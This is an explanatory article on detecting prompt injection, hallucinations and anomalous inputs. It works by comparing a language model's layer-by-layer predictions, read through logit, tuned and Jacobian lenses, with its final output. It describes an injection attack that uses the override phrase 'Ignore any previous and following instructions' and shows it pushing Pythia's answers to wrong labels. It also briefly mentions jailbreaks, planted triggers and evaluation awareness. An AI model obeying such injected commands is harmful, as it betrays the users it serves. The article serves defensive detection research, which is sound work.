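# Detecting prompt injection, hallucination and anomalous inputs from disagreement between a language model's layers and its final output

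## Layer-by-layer predictions and why they might reveal a fault

A transformer language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word piece. It computes each prediction in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and a short calculation can turn the output of any earlier layer into an intermediate prediction. Layer-disagreement detectors compare these intermediate predictions with the final one, or with the way predictions normally change from layer to layer on harmless text. They flag an input or answer as untrustworthy when the comparison looks abnormal.

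A few-shot prompt for sentiment classification might contain several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. The labelled examples are called demonstrations. Suppose the new review is full of praise, but someone has inserted a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and print "negative". A layer halfway through the model might give "positive" a probability of 70%, while the last layer gives "negative" 90% (these figures are invented). A detector could treat the change in prediction between those layers as a sign of tampering.

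The attack in this example is real, though the figures are invented. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested it on Pythia 12B, an openly released model with 12 billion parameters. They appended a message to few-shot prompts. It began "Ignore any previous and following instructions" and told the model to print a wrong answer. On SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences with two possible labels, the model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 49.1%. A model that always followed the injected instruction would have scored zero, so Pythia followed it only some of the time.

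### Reading a prediction from the middle of the model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 250,000 entries. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If h(l) is the vector after l layers, then

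h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F stands for the work of the next layer and differs from layer to layer. F has two components. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, which the formula leaves out for brevity, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then processes each position separately. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the stream as a communication channel: because layers write to it only by addition, information from an early layer can persist to the end. The last hidden state h(L) is simply the starting vector plus everything that the L layers have added.

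To get words out of h(L), the model normalises it (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by a final matrix W, the unembedding, which gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. Since every hidden state has the same length as the last one, the same operation works at any layer:

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

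This method is called the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 after finding, as Belrose and colleagues recount, that the distributions read from successive layers of GPT-2 converge fairly steadily on the final answer. At l = L, the formula gives the model's real output. At earlier layers, it gives the output the model would have produced if every later layer had added nothing. The sequence p(1), p(2), …, p(L) is called the prediction trajectory.

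Predictions read from intermediate layers are not guaranteed to make sense. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same final output, but the logit lens would then give meaningless predictions at every layer except the last. This is less likely because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so a layer that adds little leaves the coordinates nearly unchanged. Some models still give poor readings, and the tuned lens was designed to improve them by applying a trained correction for each layer before the unembedding.

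*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to track the predictions of four open models, layer by layer, on Wikipedia text. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Early predictions therefore reflect word frequency, and later layers replace them using context. When the task had a fixed set of answers, the valid options rose to the top ranks within about the first half of the model, and the later layers chose between them.

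They also checked this two-stage pattern without a lens. They copied the hidden state from a sentiment prompt into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead, and that depth matched the layer at which the lens had shown the valid options taking the top ranks. So for tasks of this type, the intermediate predictions track something the model uses. Much of the case for detection depends on a stronger claim, that a middle layer contains its own estimate of the right answer.

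### The faults a detector looks for, and how to grade it

In a prompt injection, an untrusted party places instructions in a model's input to divert it from its assigned task. The added line in the sentiment prompt is an example, but a more typical one is a web page or e-mail with hidden commands that a model reads while working for someone else. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the source given to the model. An anomalous input differs from the inputs the detector's builder regards as normal. This deliberately broad category includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get output that a model's safety training is meant to prevent) and secret trigger phrases planted during training, as well as harmless oddities such as garbled text.

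Prompt injection and anomaly are properties of the input, so a detector can in principle flag them before the model generates any text. Hallucination is a property of the answer, and it can occur even when the question is ordinary. An injection may also produce no false statement, as when a model follows a planted instruction to forward an email.

Whatever the fault, the detector gives each case a score, and researchers usually grade the detector by AUROC, the probability that a random faulty case scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose two injected prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean prompts score 0.6 and 0.2. The injected prompt scores higher in three of the four possible injected-clean pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to choose an alarm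 threshold or to predict how many false alarms an operator would face if only one prompt in ten thousand were an attack.

### Correct midway, wrong at the end

One possible reason the trajectory might reveal these faults is that the model reaches the right answer in an intermediate layer and later layers overwrite it. The best evidence for this comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studies few-shot prompts whose demonstrations are wrong.

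They used fourteen text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference and topic, and eleven models with between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. In the main condition they permuted the labels, so that, for example, every positive review in a prompt was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Each prompt contained up to 40 demonstrations, and they sampled 1,000 prompts for each setting. The accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 0.28 lower with 40 permuted demonstrations than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label that the demonstrations taught more often as their number grew, so it was also copying the false pattern.

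They then read predictions from every layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, correct and permuted demonstrations gave about the same accuracy. At what they call the critical layers, accuracy began to fall with permuted demonstrations but kept rising with correct ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They borrowed the term "overthinking" for the decline and measured it by zeroing everything the late layers add. Average accuracy over the fourteen datasets, in per cent, was as follows:

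| Model (last layer kept) | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers zeroed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (30) | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J (16) | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (32) | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so at these cut-offs only the gain for GPT-J is well above the noise. But the pattern recurs across models. In Llama2-7B, which had far more training data for its size than the others, predictions from layer 19 outperformed the full model's on all fourteen datasets.

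Halawi and colleagues traced part of the cause to late attention heads. Zeroing only these heads in GPT-J recovered nearly the whole gain (47.6%), while zeroing only the late MLPs recovered almost none (38.0%). They also found individual late heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and raise the probability of those labels. Removing five such heads, chosen on a separate toy task, shrank the gap between correct and permuted demonstrations by 38.9% on average. It is therefore plausible that the model classifies the review and late heads then copy a wrong label over the result.

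The logit lens works too poorly on GPT-Neo and BLOOM for this experiment, so Belrose and colleagues repeated it with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and on GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. With incorrect demonstrations, all three models' accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to the random baseline by the last layer.

Halawi and colleagues calibrated their measure of accuracy. In a two-label task, they counted a prediction as correct when the true label's probability exceeded that label's median over the whole dataset, which removes a layer's standing bias towards one label. A detector that processes one prompt at a time has no such median unless its builder has stored one beforehand. Without calibration, the early layers dropped to baseline on some datasets, although stopping early still often beat the full model. The results also depended on the prompt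 format and the labels. Ten of fifteen prompt formats for SST-2 showed the rise and fall in accuracy. When the labels were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", stopping early no longer did better than chance, presumably because the model could learn what the letters meant only from demonstrations that were wrong.

The evidence on injected commands is more limited than the evidence on wrong demonstrations. In a preliminary test on GPT-NeoX, Halawi and colleagues put a command to ignore previous instructions and output "NONE" in front of prompts from eight tasks. Stopping at layer 20 again outperformed the full model. The test covered only one model and one injected sentence, but it suggests that injected commands, like wrong demonstrations, may take effect in the later layers.

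### Unusual processing without a right answer

Some wrong answers do not come from a model overwriting a correct one in its later layers. If someone asks for the birthplace of an obscure chemist and the training data did not contain it, no layer will predict the right town, so there is no correct middle prediction to compare with the wrong final one. The same is true of a garbled input that has no right answer.

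After seeing the results with incorrect demonstrations, Belrose and colleagues proposed a broader hypothesis that also covers these cases. They hypothesised that anomalous inputs in general should produce different trajectories from normal ones, whether or not any intermediate layer's prediction is correct. A prediction might settle unusually early or late, or waver between candidates. A builder can record the trajectories of many normal inputs and flag any input whose trajectory is far from them. This method is attractive because it needs no labelled attacks, and nobody has examples of future attacks.

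The hypothesis predicts very little. It does not specify which layers should differ from normal or in which direction, and a difference is not necessarily a fault. A Welsh prompt may produce unusual layer-by-layer predictions in a model trained mostly on English and still get a good answer. The overwriting account applies to fewer faults, but its prediction is much more specific and therefore easier to refute.

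### Layers also disagree on ordinary hard questions

Disagreement between layers is common even when nothing is wrong, which is a problem for both accounts. On plain Wikipedia text, Gupta and colleagues found that the final layer replaces roughly 60 to 80% of the top guesses made in early layers. A detector can avoid some of this by ignoring the early layers, but late changes are common too, especially for words that carry content. Determiners first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token emerged at around layer 27 of 32.

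Belrose and colleagues linked late settling to difficulty more directly. They computed the prediction depth of multiple-choice questions, which is the layer after which the model's top answer stops changing. They then compared it with the point in training after which Pythia 12B's answer to the same question stopped changing. Questions the model learned later in training tended to have greater prediction depth, with positive rank correlations on every task they reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66.

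A bigger problem for a detector is that late settling can accompany better answers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) sampled 25 answers to each question from eight variants of recent reasoning models, using three competition-mathematics benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark. For each answer, they measured the share of tokens whose intermediate prediction came close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers. They then sorted the answers into five bins by this share and correlated it with accuracy. The correlation averaged +0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in only two. On these questions, a detector that treated late-settling answers as suspect would mostly have flagged the better ones.

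I don't think the figure shows that late settling identifies individual correct answers, because five bin averages can follow a clear trend even when individual answers vary widely. Some of the effect may also come from the kind of text in each answer. In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, function words and stock phrases settle early while results after an equals sign settle late, so an answer with more calculation and less padding would score higher for that reason alone. Still, neither limitation makes it safe to assume that disagreement means error.

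Smaller observations support this. An appendix to *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025) compares two stretches of text and finds that early and final layers differ little where the model repeats earlier content, but a lot where it reasons through mathematics. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats late settling as too common across tokens to discriminate by itself, and combines it with a second measure. The overwriting pattern is not specific to bad prompts either. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the demonstrations were correct.

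On the sentiment task, a clean prompt can produce the same change in prediction as an injected one. In the prompts that Gupta and colleagues studied, with four demonstrations and no attack, Pythia-6.9B on average favoured "positive" right up to the last layer. If such a model correctly classifies a scathing review, its prediction will change from "positive" in the middle layers to "negative" at the end. Only the timing or size of the change, compared with other clean sentiment prompts, could then distinguish the two cases, which is why Belrose and colleagues fitted their detector to trajectories from normal prompts on the same task.

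## Choosing how to read a prediction from each layer

The size and timing of a change between layers depend partly on how a builder turns hidden states into predictions. On the same injected prompt, one method might show a late switch from "positive" to "negative", while another shows "negative" from the middle of the model onwards. The main options are the logit lens, lenses with a trained correction for each layer, and a newer lens computed from derivatives. All of them require the model's hidden states and unembedding, so none works on a model available only through a text interface.

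### Where the logit lens goes wrong

The logit lens needs no training, but it applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to states from earlier layers. Those states may not suit these two steps, which the model normally applies only to last-layer states. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that at more than half the layers, the top prediction was often the last input token rather than a plausible next token.

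Even when the predictions look sensible, they can be biased. To measure the bias at a layer, Belrose and colleagues averaged each vocabulary entry's probability over many positions, once for the layer's predictions (q) and once for the final ones (p). They then computed the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over all vocabulary entries v. The result is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when q gives little probability to entries that have high probability under p. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

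A bias this large makes it hard to interpret the trajectory as an estimate that improves as evidence comes in. If the logit lens gives "the" too little probability at every early layer, its probability will rise towards the final layer on every input, so we can't learn anything about a particular input from the rise.

The bias has several likely causes. For example, if the later layers add roughly the same vector for every input, the model can come to depend on that vector as a constant offset, which the logit lens leaves out.

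Another cause is representational drift, in which the same feature may lie along different directions in the hidden state at different layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the hidden state vary together, and found that the matrices differed more between layers that were further apart. The last layer often differed sharply from those just before it. The unembedding fits the directions used in the last layer, so it can match an earlier state to the wrong words.

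Outlier dimensions, a few entries of the vector that vary far more than the rest, make this worse. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. The final normalisation rescales the vector by its overall size, so a few huge entries can shrink everything else before decoding. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that the last layer's outlier dimensions raise the scores of common words through the unembedding, and that the other dimensions have to outweigh them when a rarer word should come next. Most of these last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers of Pythia 12B, so a logit lens applied there probably misses part of the boost and underrates common words.

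### Training a correction for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both the missing offset and the drift. It applies a trained affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) before the logit lens:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

If a hidden state has d numbers, A(l) is a d × d matrix and b(l) is a vector of d numbers. The vector b(l) represents the average contribution of the later layers, and A(l) converts the layer's arrangement of features into the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator. Each layer has its own translator, and the model's weights stay fixed.

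Training needs text but no labels. The builder runs the model on ordinary text, records the final distribution p(L) at each position, and adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the average of

KL( p(L) ‖ TunedLens(h(l)) )

The translator is trained to predict the model's own output, not the true next word or the right answer to a question. A translator trained on right answers might learn to work them out from information the model never uses.

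Belrose and colleagues started every translator at A = I and b = 0, which is the logit lens. Where possible, they trained on held-out text from the model's pretraining data, in chunks of 2,048 tokens. They ran 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate that fell linearly from 1.0. Each step used about 262,000 tokens, for a total of about 66 million. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on eight A40 GPUs. The resulting lenses had much lower bias than the logit lens and gave the actual next token more probability on average. The researchers also released trained lenses for the most widely used open models of the time.

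A builder who has fine-tuned a public model may not need to train a new lens. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and used Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the transferred lens's divergence from the final output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference. They tested only one pair of models, so anyone reusing a lens after heavier fine-tuning should measure its divergence on their own text.

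A trained lens could predict the output from features that the model itself does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output when erased. Erasing a direction means setting the component along it to its average value. They then erased the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little influence on the model.

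In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from another input and compared the resulting changes in the lens's prediction and the model's output. These changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. Both models are small. The results support the claim that the lens depends on information the model uses, but a direction can influence the output even if the decoded word is not an answer the model had reached at that layer.

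The correction does not help everywhere. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that tuned lenses trained on 100 million tokens of web text removed an anomaly at the end of a Qwen model and improved readouts from Gemma-2's middle layers, but left Gemma's last layer as hard to read as before. The paper also used lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens identified the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five task families, and the tuned lens did so for only one. Steering acts directly on the hidden state, so a readout that first passes the state through a translator can point to the wrong layer.

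The tuned lens can also be less reliable on unusual inputs. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it and the logit lens on image patches that a vision encoder passes to a language model as tokens. Averaged over layers, the share of interpretable readings was 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens for one pairing of language model and encoder, and lower for the other three. In one of those three, the tuned lens raised the share at early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. Image patches are an extreme case, but the inputs a detector is meant to catch also differ from the text used to train the tuned lens's translators.

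### Smaller translators for large models

A full translator has d² + d parameters. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, one translator per layer comes to 5.4 billion parameters. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, present a cheaper design called OmniLens. It restricts the matrix to the identity plus a low-rank update:

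A(l) = I + U(l) · V(l)

Here U(l) is d × r, V(l) is r × d, and r is 64 by default. The scale factor in front of the product is 1 in the reported runs. Each translator then has 2dr + d parameters, 98.4% fewer at this width. Eighty such translators would have about 85 million parameters in total.

Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses on the 70B model because they read six points in every layer, including the attention and MLP components, plus two more at the ends of the model. Training took about 360 machine-hours on machines with four A100 processors each, compared with about 20 for an 8B model. A detector that compares only the predictions of whole layers needs about a sixth as many lenses.

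Using a low-rank lens reduces accuracy mainly in the early layers. On GPT-2 Small, the rank-64 lens chose the same top token as a full-rank lens at 88.8% of positions in the last layer but only 56.7% in the first, with an average of 70.3% over all twelve layers. A detector that counts how often the top prediction changes could therefore give quite different scores under the two lenses, even if both fit the final output about equally well. Training at low rank from the start also works better than reducing the rank afterward. Cutting a finished full-rank translator down to rank 64 raised its last-layer divergence by 54%, while one trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-rank lens.

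Memory is also a problem, because the training loss requires a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested two shortcuts. One compares the lens with the model only on the model's most probable tokens. The other computes the loss from those tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a random sample. The table gives the lens's divergence from the final output for each method on GPT-2 Small, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

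| Tokens scored in training (rank 64) | Divergence, first four layers | Divergence, last layer | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 1.019 | 0.043 | 16.3 GB |
| 512 most probable | 1.631 | 0.050 | 4.8 GB |
| 256 most probable and 256 sampled | 1.062 | 0.067 | 8.2 GB |

Training on only the most probable tokens uses the least memory, but it would distort a trajectory that starts in the early layers, so the sampled version is better for such trajectories. The sampled version's last-layer figure was slightly worse, but it varied a good deal between training runs.

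### Averaging the effect of the later layers

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Instead of training a map to match the final output, they decode a hidden state by the average effect that a small change to it has on the last layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, set out the calculation. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one number of a final hidden state per unit change in one number of the state at layer l. The model is nonlinear, so the matrix differs from prompt to prompt, and the lens uses its average:

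J(l) = average over prompts and positions t of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), summed over t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h(l)) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h(l)))

The second index is the position in the text. The sum includes later positions because attention carries a change at one token to the tokens after it. Setting J(l) to the identity gives the logit lens again.

Computing J(l) takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, where d is the number of values in a hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts, while Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. If d is 4,096, 300 passages require about 1.2 million backward passes, though software can batch them. The reference code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where hidden states have unusual statistics. Once J(l) is computed, reading a state takes one matrix multiplication.

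Some builders can use a ready-made lens instead of fitting their own. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used lenses for Qwen and Llama models from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Neuronpedia's Gemma lens was fitted to the base model, so the experimenters fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version, using 100 Wikipedia sequences. *U-Space* (2026) likewise treats the matrix as specific to one checkpoint of a model. A tuned lens transferred successfully from LLaMA to Vicuna, but this is not evidence that a Jacobian lens would transfer as well.

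This lens returns the words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either next or later. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The model has to get from the description to "heart" and from "heart" to "four", and it may write only "four". A Jacobian lens on a middle layer might show "heart". Gurnee and colleagues argue, as both Petrowitsch and colleagues and Pettyjohn and colleagues report, that a tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" on such prompts. Its training rewards it for returning "four" as soon as anything in the hidden state predicts that answer, but not for returning "heart".

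A single averaged matrix can't reproduce what nonlinear layers do on a particular input. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobian's magnitude comes from nearby positions and a few special ones, and treats the rest as noise to filter out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement, the J++-lens, groups similar hidden states, computes an average for each group and weights the groups by how well they reveal intermediate steps on a set of test questions. The weighting requires labelled examples, which the original lens doesn't need. Only some layers may be useful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reads only those between 38% and 92% of the model's depth, the range that Gurnee and colleagues identified.

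### What a large gap means under each readout

Training a tuned lens reduces the distance between each intermediate layer's prediction and the model's final prediction. A detector uses this same distance as a warning sign, so the distance that remains after training needs careful interpretation.

A translator flexible enough to turn each hidden state into any distribution would minimize its training loss by returning the average of the final distributions that follow that state in the training text. For example, ten ordinary prompts might lead to the same hidden state at layer 16. Later attention heads then bring in different information from earlier in each prompt, and the model ends up certain of "positive" on nine prompts and certain of "negative" on the tenth. The best reading at layer 16 is 90% "positive" for all ten. The divergence from the final output is 0.15 bits on each of the nine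 and 3.3 bits on the tenth. The large divergence occurs on the prompt with the rare outcome, although its hidden state at layer 16 was the same as the others'.

Real translators can only apply an affine map, so the gap also includes any computation in the later layers that an affine map cannot reproduce. In both cases, a large gap under a tuned lens means the final output was hard to predict from that layer. It does not show that the layer had settled on a different answer.

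This limits what we can conclude from the early accuracy peak in BLOOM and GPT-Neo when the models were given wrong demonstrations. The tuned lens can't have gotten the right labels from the final output, whose accuracy was at chance. But it was trained on ordinary text, so the peak may mean only that hidden states like these usually lead to the right label, not that the model had already chosen it.

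The common words that Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found in the first layer of Pythia-6.9B also need careful interpretation, because a tuned lens would show common words there even if the model had formed no guess. When a hidden state contains almost no information about the next word, a translator does best by returning the average output, which is close to word frequency.

These properties can help or hinder detection. If late attention heads pick up an injected command, the final output becomes hard to predict from the middle layers and the gap grows. If the middle layers already contain enough information to predict the injected answer, the lens may predict it there and leave almost no gap. Training the lens on attacked prompts would make this more likely, because the translator would learn to predict the outcome of the attack. A builder who wants to measure the gap should keep attacks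 out of the lens's training text.

The logit lens has the opposite fault. It isn't trained to match the final output, so it doesn't learn to predict what later layers will compute, but it can show a gap of several bits because it decodes the layer badly. Comparing each layer's gap with its usual value on normal inputs removes the constant part of this error but not the part that varies with the input. For example, if the lens predicts the last token read, the gap will shrink wherever the text repeats a token and grow wherever it doesn't, whether or not anyone has tampered with the prompt. The lens may still be useful if its readings change consistently under attack. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that on the easier injection tasks it detected attacks about as well as trained lenses in GPT-2 and Llama 3.

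With a Jacobian lens, the gap does not measure disagreement about the next word. In the question about the heart, a middle layer might show "heart" and the last layer "four", which is a large difference even though the answer is correct and the model reached it by a sensible route. The formula also has no counterpart to b(l) to adjust its probabilities to match the model's average output.

People who use the Jacobian lens for detection tend to look at which words appear in its readings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* adds up the probabilities of groups of words related to testing or deployment. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out that the lens is not a yes-or-no detector, and they fit a classifier to its readings using labelled clean and injected prompts. Both methods use intermediate layers, but neither measures how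 far those layers' predictions are from the final one.

### Matching the readout to the job

The logit lens is usually the sensible one to try first, because a builder can check within minutes whether its predictions on normal text look like plausible next words. If they don't, or if the gap between a layer's prediction and the final output is large on every input, a trained lens is worth the extra work.

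| Purpose | Readout | Access and budget | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick prototype, or choosing a layer to steer | Logit lens | Hidden states and unembedding; no fitting | Gaps caused by poor decoding |
| Following next-word predictions in a small or medium model | Tuned lens | Also needs ordinary text; about an hour on eight processors, or a released lens | Skipping ahead to the final answer |
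| The same in a model of around 70 billion parameters | Low-rank tuned lens | Also needs a multi-machine cluster for training | Less reliable early layers, as well as skipping ahead |
| Finding concepts the model has not written down | Jacobian lens | Gradients through the whole model, or a ready-made lens for the exact checkpoint | Mistaking an intermediate concept for disagreement |

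## Turning layer predictions into a warning score

For a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, a lens produces about 4.1 million probabilities at each token position. A detector has to reduce them to one number to compare with a threshold. It usually computes a few features from the layers' predictions, then applies a statistical rule to decide whether those features are abnormal.

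Published features are of four kinds: the divergence between a layer and the final output, the entropy of each layer's prediction, the whole prediction trajectory, and the depth at which the prediction settles. Only some of them measure disagreement. To see how they differ, suppose a model whose vocabulary contains only three cities completes "The capital of France is". Layer A leans towards the final answer, while layer B favours a different city.

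| | Paris | Lyon | Rome | KL from final output | Jensen-Shannon from final output | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.802 |
| Layer A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 1.030 |
| Layer B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.168 | 0.253 | 0.802 |

### Divergence from the final output

The most direct measure of disagreement is the KL divergence, which the previous section applied to average predictions. A detector computes KL(p ‖ q) for one input at a time, where p is the final distribution and q is the layer's. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. For layer A, the divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851. For layer B, it is 1.168, almost fourteen times as large.

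KL divergence has no upper limit and depends heavily on how little probability the layer gives the model's eventual answer. Suppose a layer gives Lyon 0.3, Paris one in a thousand and Rome the rest. Its KL divergence from the final output is 4.3 nats. If Paris drops to one in a million, the divergence rises to 9.1, although the layer gave Paris a negligible probability in both cases. A lens that decodes early layers badly will produce many such differences.

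The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the example with the tiny probabilities, it only rises from 0.370 to 0.374. Some indirect evidence supports preferring it to KL. *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (2025) reports that KL was high in the middle layers whether or not the model was hallucinating, so it didn't separate the two cases. But that test compared the model's internal states on different phrasings of the same question, not a layer with the final output.

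Some methods compare each layer with its neighbour instead. *SAKED* (2026), which deals with models that describe images, computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between consecutive layers and treats low values as a sign of stable knowledge. The results can differ greatly from those of a comparison with the final layer. If a prediction moves from Rome to Paris in ten small steps, each pair of neighbouring layers nearly agrees, while the first and last layers disagree completely.

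### Entropy at each layer

Entropy measures how widely a layer spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H(q) = −Σ q(v) · ln q(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same share. The formula uses only the layer's own distribution, so entropy does not measure disagreement with the final output. Layer B has the same three probabilities as the final output in a different order, so its entropy is also 0.802. A detector that used only entropy would miss the reversal from Rome to Paris and would rate layer A as more unusual than layer B.

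Entropy can also reveal faults that divergence can't. Suppose a model doesn't know a chemist's birthplace, and every layer, including the last, gives three towns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. All the divergences are zero, but the entropy is 1.089 nats, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three options. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such entropies to detect hallucinations, so its method reads the intermediate layers without measuring whether they disagree with the answer.

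### The trajectory as a list of features

A builder can also keep the predictions themselves and let a later step decide which patterns are abnormal. For multiple-choice prompts, Belrose and colleagues recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer and joined the results into one long list. If the example model had only three layers, in the order A, B and final, the list would contain nine numbers:

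(−0.69, −1.20, −1.61, −2.30, −1.61, −0.36, −0.36, −1.61, −2.30)

When a task had only two possible answers, they kept the difference between the two log-probabilities, which leaves one number per layer.

The disagreement between the layers and the output can be computed from the list if it includes the final layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues appended the final distribution in their version of the experiment. But a detector fitted to such lists responds to anything unusual about them. If predictions on clean prompts normally settle only in the late layers, the detector may flag a prompt on which every layer gives Paris a probability of 0.99, even though the layers and the output barely disagree.

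The list also shows the model's final answer. If nearly all the clean prompts used for fitting have the answer "positive", a clean prompt with the answer "negative" may look abnormal regardless of what happened in the middle layers. Balancing the answers in the clean set reduces this problem. Ordering the options by their final probability also helps, because the first number for each layer then always refers to the model's final answer.

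### Prediction depth and reversals

Prediction depth reduces the trajectory to a single layer number. Write top(l) for the token with the highest probability at layer l. Then

depth = the smallest l for which top(l) = top(l+1) = … = top(L)

In the three-layer example, the top tokens are Paris, Rome and Paris. Layer A's match with the final output doesn't count because the top token changes at layer B, so the prediction settles only at the last layer. A builder can also count how many times the top token changes, which is twice here.

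Depth measures disagreement with the final output only in the top token, so a layer that gives Rome a probability of 0.51 and another token 0.49 counts the same as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Small differences in definition can also shift the depth by one. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses the layer at which the final top answer replaces a different one, while Belrose and colleagues count the layers after which the answer stops changing. Some software also numbers the input embedding as layer 0.

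Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, measure reversals without relying on the top token. They subtract each layer's distribution from the next to get the change Δ(l) = p(l) − p(l−1), then take the cosine of the angle between successive changes:

c(l) = Δ(l) · Δ(l−1) / ( ‖Δ(l)‖ · ‖Δ(l−1)‖ )

A cosine near 1 means that two layers moved the prediction in the same direction, and a cosine near −1 means that they moved it in opposite directions. From A to B the change is (−0.4, −0.1, 0.5), and from B to the final output it is (0.6, 0, −0.6). The cosine is −0.98, so the two changes are in almost opposite directions.

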